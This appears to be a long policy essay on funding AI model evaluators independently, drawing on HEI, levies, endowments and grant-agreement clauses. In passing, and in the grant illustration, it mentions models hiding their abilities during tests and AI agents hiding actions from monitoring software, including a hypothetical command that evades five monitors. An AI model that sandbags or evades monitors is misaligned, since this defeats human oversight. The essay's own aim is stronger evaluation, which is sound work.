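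Somebody also has to act on the reports. In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which faced real penalties. If nobody does the same for AI, honest reports on models might inform the public without changing the models.

### The Health Effects Institute

For more than 45 years, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has studied how air pollution affects health, with money from funders that often disagree. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, supplies some of it, and vehicle makers supply more. Neither would readily trust research that the other controlled.

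HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, reproduces EPA's description of how HEI works. HEI consults EPA, the industry and others when it writes its five-year research plan, so the funders influence the agenda. A research committee then invites proposals, outside experts score them, and the committee selects studies. The board of directors reviews the selection process before giving final approval. When a study is finished, a separate review committee has experts examine it and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses alongside the report.

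Funders help set the broad purpose and have some influence over research questions, but they do not pick the researchers or edit the findings. HEI still holds researchers accountable for the quality of their work. The review committee has less reason to defend the study because it did not choose it, and readers get the committee's criticism together with the result.

HEI's best-known dispute concerned research that it had not funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported higher death rates in American cities with more fine-particle pollution. A larger study using American Cancer Society data reached a similar conclusion, and EPA relied on both when it tightened its limits in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised confidentiality to the people they studied. Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to let HEI arrange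 an independent reanalysis instead. HEI selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, gave it access to the original data, and had an expert panel supervise its work. In 2000 the team reported that it had reproduced the main results but had also found complications, including a stronger link between pollution and death among people with less education.

Vehicle makers therefore helped pay for an institute that confirmed evidence for stricter rules. Critics of EPA were still demanding raw data two decades after the reanalysis, but it offers a way to deal with redactions in AI reports. A second team, chosen by neither Anthropic nor METR, could read the unredacted version of METR's October 2026 assessment and tell the public whether the evidence supported its conclusions.

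HEI's recent work also includes findings that might be unwelcome to carmakers. In its annual report, HEI (2025) describes a study that found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local measures against traffic congestion had made little difference. This is some evidence that the funders don't control findings, but it doesn't show whether HEI has left studies uncommissioned because its funders were not interested.

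The institute's public money is less secure than its procedures. In September 2025, EPA awarded it $15 million for the five years to August 2030, or $3 million a year. A few months earlier, the president had proposed a budget of $4.16 billion for the whole agency in fiscal 2026, which EPA (2025) describes as a 54% decrease. Congress decides the budget, and the award went ahead despite the proposal. But EPA made the award a month after the president had ordered agencies to allow termination for convenience in new discretionary grants. HigherGov also lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the award's goals, although the research is into whether car exhaust makes people ill. Nothing suggests that this has affected a study, but it shows that a funder can redescribe a body's purpose without interfering with its committees.

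HEI's model depends on funders with opposing interests. Vehicle makers would object if EPA wanted to exaggerate a danger, and EPA would object if vehicle makers wanted to hide one. A fund supported only by AI developers would lack this check, because they might all prefer gentler tests. Money from governments, insurers or large customers would help provide it.

### Six designs for AI

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a pooled industry fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion each, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period. The plan also includes a protected way to report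 interference and sanctions on companies that retaliate.

Under this plan, companies would no longer pay their own evaluators directly, and contributions would rise as development grew. But joining is voluntary, so a company angered by a report could stop paying. The formula is also open to argument, because a company that builds a data centre for both AI and ordinary cloud services would have to decide how much of it counts.

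Philanthropic pools similarly protect evaluators from individual donors. If twenty foundations give to one fund, none can easily demand that a grantee change its method, but the fund's managers gain the power the donors give up. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, initially ran the AI Safety Fund, and Koivula and Tlaie cite this as a precedent. A pool that publishes its grants but not the size of each donor's gift can also make influence harder to see.

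A levy removes the company's option to stop paying. Since 2002 American law has required companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can take legal action against companies that don't pay. This levy is only a partial comparison for AI, because it pays for inspecting auditors whom companies still hire and pay themselves. The arrangement resembles the repeat checks in Gujarat without the random assignment or the central pool. Drug companies' fees to the US Food and Drug Administration are closer to what AI needs, since they help pay for reviews of the companies' own products by an agency the companies did not choose.

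An endowment protects an evaluator from the threat that funders will not renew their support, but a large one is expensive. If METR invested its $71 million in commitments and spent 4% of it a year, its annual budget would be $2.84 million. That is about $81,000 for each of its 35 or so staff, with nothing left for computers or rent. At the same rate, an evaluator that costs $20 million a year would need a $500 million endowment. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, has a cheaper arrangement. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, intended to last six years, and trustees must consent before anyone can end a board member's contract. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on Meta for more, so the trust only postpones the renewal decision that an endowment would remove.

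Canada has put a research body between its government and some AI safety researchers. When it set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, it split the work between two organisations. CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), a research charity, runs a programme in which researchers propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a government agency, carries out projects that the government directs. This division is sensible, because ministers who need a particular question answered can take it to the National Research Council and have less reason to interfere with the researchers at CIFAR. The government still decides how much money each side gets, so expert selection, as under the Haldane principle, protects the choice of project better than the total budget.

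The *International AI Safety Report* separates funding from writing. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK government has paid for and housed the staff who support it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Governments and international organisations nominate a panel that advises on drafts, but the independent experts who write it have full discretion over its content. The governments did limit its scope to summarising evidence about the risks of general-purpose AI, without recommending policies. The report also relies on existing research, so it cannot reveal a fault that a company has kept secret.

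| Design | What it takes out of the funder's hands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry fund | Each company's choice of evaluator, and with it much of its influence over method, staff and findings | Companies can leave, refuse access and shape the fund's broad purpose |
| Philanthropic pool | A single donor's say over question, method, staff and findings | The pool's managers can control any of these. Donors can stop giving |
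| Levy on developers | A company's decision whether to keep paying, and its choice of evaluator if a separate body makes assignments | Legislators control broad purpose and can repeal the levy. Access needs its own rule |
| Endowment | Potentially all six levels, once the donor has given the money | The donor sets the original purpose and may choose the first trustees |
| Research council | A minister's choice of individual questions, methods and researchers | Ministers set the broad purpose and budget. Publication depends on the grant agreement |
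| Independently written report | Control over findings, and much of the choice of method | Governments choose the subject and whether to commission another report |

A levy with separate assignment is the strongest of these options for testing unreleased models, because it is the only one that a developer can neither opt out of nor direct towards an evaluator it prefers. It works only if the law also gives evaluators access to the models. A council or an endowment is better for inventing new tests, since both can fund a team for years without directing its work.

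### California's law and the November 2026 proposal

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, concerns independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and risk. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for official designation by demonstrating "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but neither developers nor the businesses that use their systems have to be evaluated. The law therefore requires independence for official status, but a developer that volunteers for evaluation still has a reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

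An Illinois law adopted in July 2026 goes further. Starting in 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit of catastrophic risks by auditors who are "financially independent" of frontier companies. If a developer's fee counts as financial dependence, someone else will have to pay for the audit.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would oblige companies to pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale. One public or nonprofit body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work, with help from a committee whose members serve fixed terms. Companies could give technical advice but not vote. They could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but they could not pick a replacement.

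Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would pay them at agreed stages, such as when they finish collecting data, and would never see the findings, so it could not punish evaluators for them. It would also keep a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. An arbitrator could order a company to hand over evidence it had withheld. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence for a conclusion, so companies could not pass by withholding evidence.

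Under the paper's proposed conflict-of-interest rules, evaluators could not sell advice or repairs to companies they assess. Staff could not work on an evaluation if they or their immediate family owned shares in the company. Nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

This is the most complete of the designs, and much of it matches what worked in Gujarat. The paper acknowledges that several of the institutions the design needs do not exist yet, and the people qualified to run them are mostly those already doing evaluations. Two of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could benefit from such a fund. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but the people who write the rules for qualification should not then apply for the money.

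### Can a fund become the new master?

An evaluator that now depends on several companies and donors might come to depend on one administrator. Under the November proposal, the administrator would choose between detailed plans, so it would influence research questions and methods even without seeing any findings. If it thought that models could not hide their abilities during tests, evaluators would soon stop offering to check for this, and every report could omit that danger even if it were honest.

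HEI's separate selection and review committees reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the same specialists may sit on both. Having more than one source of money would be safer. A levy could pay for routine tests of established risks, while foundations and research councils support people developing new methods. Evaluators should also remain free to publish work that the fund declined to support.

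Legislators can capture a levy more directly. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting board and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. Congress must renew drug review fees every five years, and the industry negotiates performance goals with the agency, including review deadlines. A legislature could also use a levy to narrow what evaluators examine. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people. A high threshold is defensible for emergency powers, but it would be much less sensible as a limit on what evaluators may study, because they can't know how serious a fault is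 until they have looked.

Advance payments and a reserve give evaluators some protection. If a fund always held two years' money, legislators could still close it, but evaluators could finish and publish their current work first. The reserve would not help if the law governing the fund let the legislature take the balance back.

The objection that distance protects poor work applies much more to some designs than to others. The Gujarat auditors were further from their clients than before, but they also faced more checks on their accuracy. HEI publishes expert criticism with each study. The November proposal would classify completed evaluations as acceptable, needing corrections or seriously faulty, and would give no new work to an evaluator with repeated failures. But it would pay evaluators for using qualified staff and following an approved plan, and they could do both perfectly and still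 miss an important fault. Tests with planted faults would be a better way to decide who gets the next assignment.

An endowed evaluator is the hardest to correct, because it can ignore criticism and still pay its staff. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute uses its endowment to support scientists who have none of their own. A donor to AI evaluation could similarly endow a fund that supports several evaluators for five or seven years at a time. The donor could not pressure the fund by threatening to withdraw money, and the evaluators would still have to show that their tests worked to have their funding renewed.

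## How can a grant agreement protect the funder without giving it control of the research?

Until such a fund exists, most evaluators will sign a separate agreement with each funder. Much of their independence will depend on terms such as who may change the project and how long the funder may delay a report.

Several funders publish their terms. UKRI's *Standard terms and conditions of grant*, last revised in April 2026, apply to research grants from seven of its councils. In the United States, title 2, part 200 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR 200) governs federal grants and cooperative agreements. The Royal Academy of Engineering, a charity that makes awards to engineers, has its own conditions. The closest model for AI safety is a template from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the projects it funds through the Alignment Project.

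A clause can be strict without giving the funder any control over the research. But if the funder would have had different rights had the evaluator done the same work and found the opposite, the clause gives it some power over findings. A right to reclaim money spent on an unrelated project passes this test, but a right to end a grant that embarrasses the funder fails, because only an unwelcome finding would trigger it. UKRI's penalty for late accounts is harsh but passes, because it depends on when the accounts arrive and not on whether the model was safe. If the final expenditure statement arrives more than three months after a grant ends, UKRI reclaims 20% of what the recipient spent, which would be £600,000 on a £3 million grant.

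All the wordings in the tables below are illustrations. Most published terms fall somewhere between the two columns.

### Purpose, spending and changes of plan

| Clause | Wording that protects the funder | Wording that lets it steer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The evaluator will study whether monitoring software catches AI agents that hide their actions. | The evaluator will show how monitoring software makes AI agents safe, in line with the funder's current priorities. |
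| The funder's interests | The funder may use its powers only to protect the interests listed in this agreement. | The funder may use its powers to protect its interests, including its reputation. |
| Permitted spending | The evaluator may move money between salaries, computing and publication if the spending serves the purpose. | The funder must approve each payment and may refuse any that it considers unhelpful. |
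| Financial reports and audit | An independent auditor will certify each year that the evaluator spent the money on the purpose. | The evaluator will report its results every month, and the funder may then reset its targets. |
| Changes of plan | The evaluator needs consent to change the purpose, but not to change its methods. | The funder may change the work at any time by written notice. |

A purpose clause should state the question the research will address. If it states the answer, an honest result that contradicts it breaches the agreement. If it refers to the funder's current priorities, the purpose can change without anyone amending the text.

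A grant agreement can list the only interests the funder may use its powers to protect. The list can include honest spending, fidelity to the grant's purpose, research integrity, lawful conduct, security and proper use of the funder's name. It can exclude the funder's wish to avoid embarrassment over a finding. If the agreement instead lets the funder act "reasonably", the two sides may disagree about whether avoiding a scandal is a reasonable ground for acting. The list can also omit value for money, which the funder can consider when it decides whether to renew the grant.

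UKRI lets recipients move money between some budget headings without asking, provided that it still serves the project's agreed aims. In May 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed a much tighter rule for publication costs as part of a rewrite of the federal grant rules, 2 CFR 200. According to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026), recipients could charge these costs to a grant only if a statute required it or the agency approved them in advance, case by case. An agency that disliked a finding could then make it harder to publish by refusing to approve the costs, without forbidding publication.

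DSIT's template lets recipients spend a research grant on publishing and publicising results. Like the US expenditure-responsibility rule, it bars them from spending the grant on lobbying, but it lets them use the money to give evidence to parliamentary committees, for example about a dangerous gap in the law. This division is fair as long as the agreement makes clear that recommendations in a report do not count as lobbying.

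For audits, UKRI may inspect the records it reasonably needs to check "the regularity and propriety of grant expenditure". US agencies must also measure whether recipients achieve the programme's goals, under a section of 2 CFR 200 reproduced by NCDA (2025), a US community development association. Performance measures need not steer the research if they concern the quality and amount of work and stay fixed. Under DSIT's template, however, the recipient reports on its performance every month, and after each monthly review the department may redefine the measures or cut the grant. This gives officials a good deal of influence over what the evaluator does next. Monthly accounts and a yearly scientific report would protect the department's money just as well.

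The rules on changes of plan differ even more. Under the US federal regulations published in eCFR, a recipient needs approval to change a project's scope, objective or key personnel, and agencies ordinarily need OMB's consent to require further approvals. UKRI asks recipients to consult it about significant changes, and may then revise or end the grant. Under DSIT's template, the recipient may not make any changes, but the department may change the scope of the work with reasonable written notice, so it could move a team funded to study deception onto cyberattacks.

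A funder has some reason to want the power to approve a new project leader, since it chose the project partly because of the people. But it could use this power to keep out a critic. The agreement can let the funder reject a new leader only over competence and leave all other appointments to the evaluator.

This wording offers little protection if the funder can change it alone. UKRI may amend its terms at any time, with immediate effect on existing grants, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Conditions of Award* give it a similar right. A funder with thousands of grants can't renegotiate each one whenever the law changes, but it could keep the right to make legally required changes and agree that all others need both parties' signatures.

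### Integrity and security

| Clause | Wording that protects the funder | Wording that lets it steer |
|---|---|---|
| Research integrity | The evaluator will investigate credible allegations of misconduct and report the outcome to the funder. | The funder may end the grant if it considers the research irresponsible or unbalanced. |
| Security and confidentiality | The evaluator will keep hazardous material on secured machines and protect information that the funder marks as confidential when supplying it. | Everything the project produces is confidential until the funder releases it. |

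Under UKRI's terms, the recipient investigates alleged misconduct. It must tell UKRI within a month of deciding to open a formal investigation, and later report the findings and any action it took. This gives some protection against a company that responds to a damaging report by accusing the researchers of misconduct, because UKRI learns whether the investigation upheld the accusation. If the funder could instead end a grant because the research was "unbalanced", it would be judging the conclusions.

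UKRI also expects recipients to have a security management plan and relevant certification. Such requirements cost a small evaluator money but do not affect its conclusions, so the grant should cover the cost.

Confidentiality clauses are more dangerous because they can discourage an evaluator from publishing. DSIT's template defines confidential information to include "any information developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". Read alone, that would cover every finding. But the recipient only has to keep secret what belongs to the department, and the recipient owns the material it produces, so it can probably publish freely. A cautious lawyer could still advise a small evaluator to ask for permission first. One sentence stating that the evaluator's findings are not the department's confidential information would remove the doubt.

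### Publication, ownership and disclosure

| Clause | Wording that protects the funder | Wording that lets it steer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before publication | The evaluator will send each report to the funder 30 days before publication, and may publish when the 30 days end. | The evaluator will not publish until the funder has finished its review. |
| Redaction | The funder may require removal only of material in the listed categories, and the report will mark each removal. | The funder may remove sensitive or misleading material. |
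| Ownership of data and tools | The evaluator owns its data and tools. The funder may use them, except for test questions that must stay secret. | The funder owns everything the project produces. |
| Disclosure of the funding | Each report will name the funder and state what it supplied. | The evaluator may not name the funder without its consent. |

UKRI's terms set no notice period for publication. The grant holder must publish the results "in accordance with normal academic practice", subject to the research organisation's own procedures. That is good protection at a university, but an evaluator that tests unreleased models under confidentiality agreements doesn't follow normal academic practice, so it needs a more explicit right to publish.

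When a funder has a right to notice, the agreement must specify what happens if it does not reply, because otherwise the funder could block a report by never answering. Under the University of Oxford's *Sub-Award Agreement* (2026), which passes grant money on to other organisations, the party that wants to publish can eventually be "free to assume" that the others have no objection.

A redaction clause can't fully pass the test of the opposite result. If an evaluator finds a way round a safeguard, its report may contain instructions that an attacker could use, whereas a report that the safeguard held would not. The agreement therefore has to limit the funder's power by defining narrowly what can be redacted, setting a deadline and letting somebody else decide disputes. "Misleading" should never be grounds for redaction, because whether a report is misleading is usually the scientific question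 in dispute. A funder that thinks a report is misleading can publish a reply instead.

The US rules on ownership are a useful model. Under eCFR's *§ 200.315 Intangible property*, the recipient owns what it creates. The rest of the section, reproduced in Authors Alliance's *LPOA—Appendix A* (2024), lets the government publish and use the work and data without paying. The government can therefore ensure that the public benefits, but it gains no right to stop the recipient from publishing. UKRI normally leaves intellectual property with whoever generated it, though it may keep ownership in individual cases.

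Even a funder's right to share a recipient's material can undermine an AI evaluation. DSIT's template lets the department copy, publish and sub-license that material to support other projects. If it included a benchmark's secret questions, the department could pass them to an AI developer, whose models could then train on them. An evaluator should exclude test questions from the licence until it retires them.

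UKRI requires publications to acknowledge its support. Oxford's agreement restricts the use of another party's name in press releases, which prevents false claims of endorsement. The evaluator should still be free to state who paid, since it can lose a lot of trust if a contract stops it from doing so, as happened with FrontierMath.

### Termination and disputes

| Clause | Wording that protects the funder | Wording that lets it steer |
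|---|---|---|
| Suspension, termination and repayment | The funder may reclaim misspent money, and may suspend or end the grant for a serious breach that the evaluator fails to correct. If it ends the grant for any other reason, it will pay six months' funding. | The funder may suspend or end the grant whenever this is in its interest, and may reclaim money already spent. |
| Disputes | An outside reviewer whom both sides have chosen will decide disputes, including those about termination. | The funder's decision is final. |

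Public funders already have wide powers to end grants. UKRI may end one at any time with reasonable notice. It will pay for commitments that it agrees are unavoidable, but not for redundancies. DSIT's template lets either side end the grant with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). A covering letter replaces an earlier notice period of three months with this one. DSIT also refuses to pay the costs of dismissing staff.

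The template's list of defaults goes further. The department may suspend or end a grant, or reclaim the full amount, if it considers progress unsatisfactory or if any employee of the recipient "otherwise brings the Authority into disrepute". If a researcher said on the radio that the government had ignored a dangerous fault, an angry official could claim that this brought the department into disrepute. The department could protect its reputation from real misconduct by limiting the disrepute clause to fraud, fabricated data, unlawful conduct and false claims of endorsement.

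Under eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, US agencies may end a grant over changed priorities only if its terms clearly and unambiguously allow it. OMB introduced this ground for termination in 2020, in a set of changes that it justified as better stewardship and value for money (Federal Register, *Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, 2020). The think tank Capital Research Center had asked for stronger termination powers, which it thought would make government more efficient. Its argument is reasonable, because a grant can continue after the problem it was meant to solve has gone.

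OMB's 2026 proposal would add the August 2025 order's termination for convenience to the regulation. Agencies could end a grant whenever they judged that doing so served their interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). They could also suspend grants for up to 90 days, and recipients could no longer appeal discretionary terminations within the agency, according to Mondaq's *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards* (2026). Recipients could still go to court, but 90 days without funding could do lasting harm to a small evaluator even if the agency then resumed the grant.

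Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) reports that a temporary spending law prevents OMB from finalising the proposal before 11 December 2026. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB is preparing for another temporary law lasting until 31 March, which would prolong the delay if Congress repeated the ban. Meanwhile, more than 100 organisations have complained that other agencies are trying to make similar changes on their own. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that these agencies include the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research.

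A right to appeal matters most when the funder stops paying, but DSIT's dispute procedure excludes disagreements about its right to withhold money or end a grant. Other disagreements go to the two project contacts and then, after 15 working days, to more senior people on each side, with nobody independent involved. UKRI's terms leave disputes to the English courts, which are independent but may be too slow and expensive for an evaluator that has just lost its income.

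### An illustration: a £3 million grant

For example, a government department might give a nonprofit evaluator £3 million over three years to find out whether monitoring software catches AI agents that hide their actions. The agreement would use the protective wording above, and neither side could change its terms alone.

The department pays £250,000 at the start of each quarter for the first 30 months, a total of £2.5 million. On the first day it also places £500,000 in reserve with an independent trustee. If the grant runs its full course, the reserve pays for the last six months. If the department ends the grant early without proving a serious breach, the trustee gives the reserve to the evaluator. The department never pays more than £3 million, but it must pay £750,000 on the first day instead of £250,000. DSIT would have to change its template to allow this, because under the current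 one it pays for work only after the recipient has paid for it and ordinarily makes recipients return unspent money.

The evaluator sends the department every report 30 days before publication. The department may comment on anything but may require removals in only three categories:

- personal data
- information that the department or a company marked as confidential when supplying it
- operating details that would materially help an attacker

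If the two sides disagree, an outside reviewer decides within ten working days. The evaluator publishes the rest of the report on day 30, so a dispute about one paragraph delays only that paragraph, normally by no more than about two weeks.

Suppose an auditor finds that the evaluator spent £120,000 of the grant on a study of chatbot manners. The department deducts this from the next instalment, which falls to £130,000, and may suspend further payments until the evaluator improves its controls. The clauses work well here because the auditor needs only invoices and timesheets. They work less well if the money went on studying agents that hide their reasons instead of their actions. The reviewer would then have to decide whether the study served the grant's purpose, which would depend on how broadly the two sides had defined it.

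An embarrassing finding is a harder test of the agreement. Suppose the evaluator finds that the monitoring software misses 40% of hidden actions, and the department has just bought it for its own staff. The department asks the evaluator to leave out the purchase, which is already public. None of the three categories covers this, so the reviewer refuses the request and the evaluator publishes on day 30. The department has had a month to prepare its reply, which is fair. The agreement stops the department from censoring the report, but it doesn't stop the evaluator from changing "40%" to "a minority" before sending the draft, to protect its next grant.

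The evaluator might also discover a command that hides an agent from five monitoring products. It should tell the products' makers at once, and the agreement should state that the 30-day period does not apply to such warnings. The department can have the command removed from the report, but not the finding that five products failed. Once the makers have fixed the products, the evaluator can ask the reviewer to restore the command. Until the command is restored, other scientists cannot repeat the test unless they see it in confidence.

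Sending the draft to the department is itself risky, because more people then have the command. UKRI warns that it may have to release grant information under the Freedom of Information Act, although exemptions exist. It would be safer to let a few officials read the dangerous passage on the evaluator's secured machine.

Finally, suppose a new government wants to spend the money on something else and ends the grant after 15 months. The department has paid £1.25 million in instalments and keeps the remaining £1.25 million. The reserve supports the evaluator for another six months, until month 21. This gives the evaluator time to finish and publish its current study and its staff time to find other work, whereas DSIT's template would have given them six weeks.

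The agreement lets an elected government end the grant when its priorities change, but a minister who is furious about a report can end it on the same terms, and may think £500,000 a small price. The temptation shrinks over time, because ending the grant saves the department £1.25 million at month 15, £500,000 at month 24 and nothing from month 30. By then, however, the evaluator is waiting for a decision on its next grant.

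### The freedom not to renew

After the three years, the department owes the evaluator nothing and needs no reason to refuse another grant. Suppose the evaluator thinks it has an 80% chance of renewal after a mild report and a 50% chance after a harsh one. If renewal would bring another £3 million, a harsh report lowers the evaluator's expected funding by £900,000 (30% of £3 million), almost twice the reserve.

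A contract can't simply take away a funder's freedom not to renew a grant. The funder must be able to stop paying for poor work, and a grant it could never end would amount to an endowment. Foundations might also make fewer first grants if each one committed them forever. But several partial remedies can make the next grant depend less on what the research finds.

Longer grants give a funder fewer chances to punish an evaluator. Over 15 years, a funder that gives three-year grants makes four renewal decisions, while one that gives five-year grants makes two. However, a weak evaluator also keeps its money for longer. A review halfway through each grant could address this if the funder may end the grant only for failures that it listed at the start, such as tests that independent teams cannot reproduce.

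The department could also decide on renewal early. If it decides at month 24 whether to give another three years, an evaluator that is turned down has a year to look for other money. One that is renewed can publish a harsh report in month 26 and not face another decision until month 60. A report due in month 23 could still affect the decision, though, so the evaluator may be tempted to hold it back for a few weeks. To reduce that temptation, the department could ask outside reviewers to score the evaluator's methods without seeing its results, and renew if the score passes a level announced in advance.

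Having several funders does more to help an evaluator stay open than to help it report candidly. Suppose four funders each provide a quarter of its income, and each has a 30% chance of leaving after a harsh report. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.8% (0.3⁴), compared with 30% for a sole funder. But the evaluator still loses 30% of its income on average, so it still has a reason to please its funders. If the four think alike, they may all leave together.

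A grant agreement can make it harder for an evaluator to reduce its dependence on one funder by taking money from others. Under DSIT's template, the department may refuse to let a recipient accept contributions to the funded project from anyone else. It may also treat the recipient as in default for taking money from an organisation whose activities are likely to embarrass the department. An evaluator should have to disclose its other funders and must not charge two funders for the same work, but it should not need one funder's permission to take money from another.

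The department could also promise the evaluator a further £500,000 if it does not renew the grant. In the illustration, the evaluator has no reserve left by month 36, because the reserve paid for the last six months. The extra money would give it half a year to finish its reports and look for new support, and would raise the department's maximum cost by about 17%, from £3 million to £3.5 million. The evaluator would still lose far more than £500,000 if the department left, so this payment works best together with an early decision on renewal, which costs the department almost nothing.
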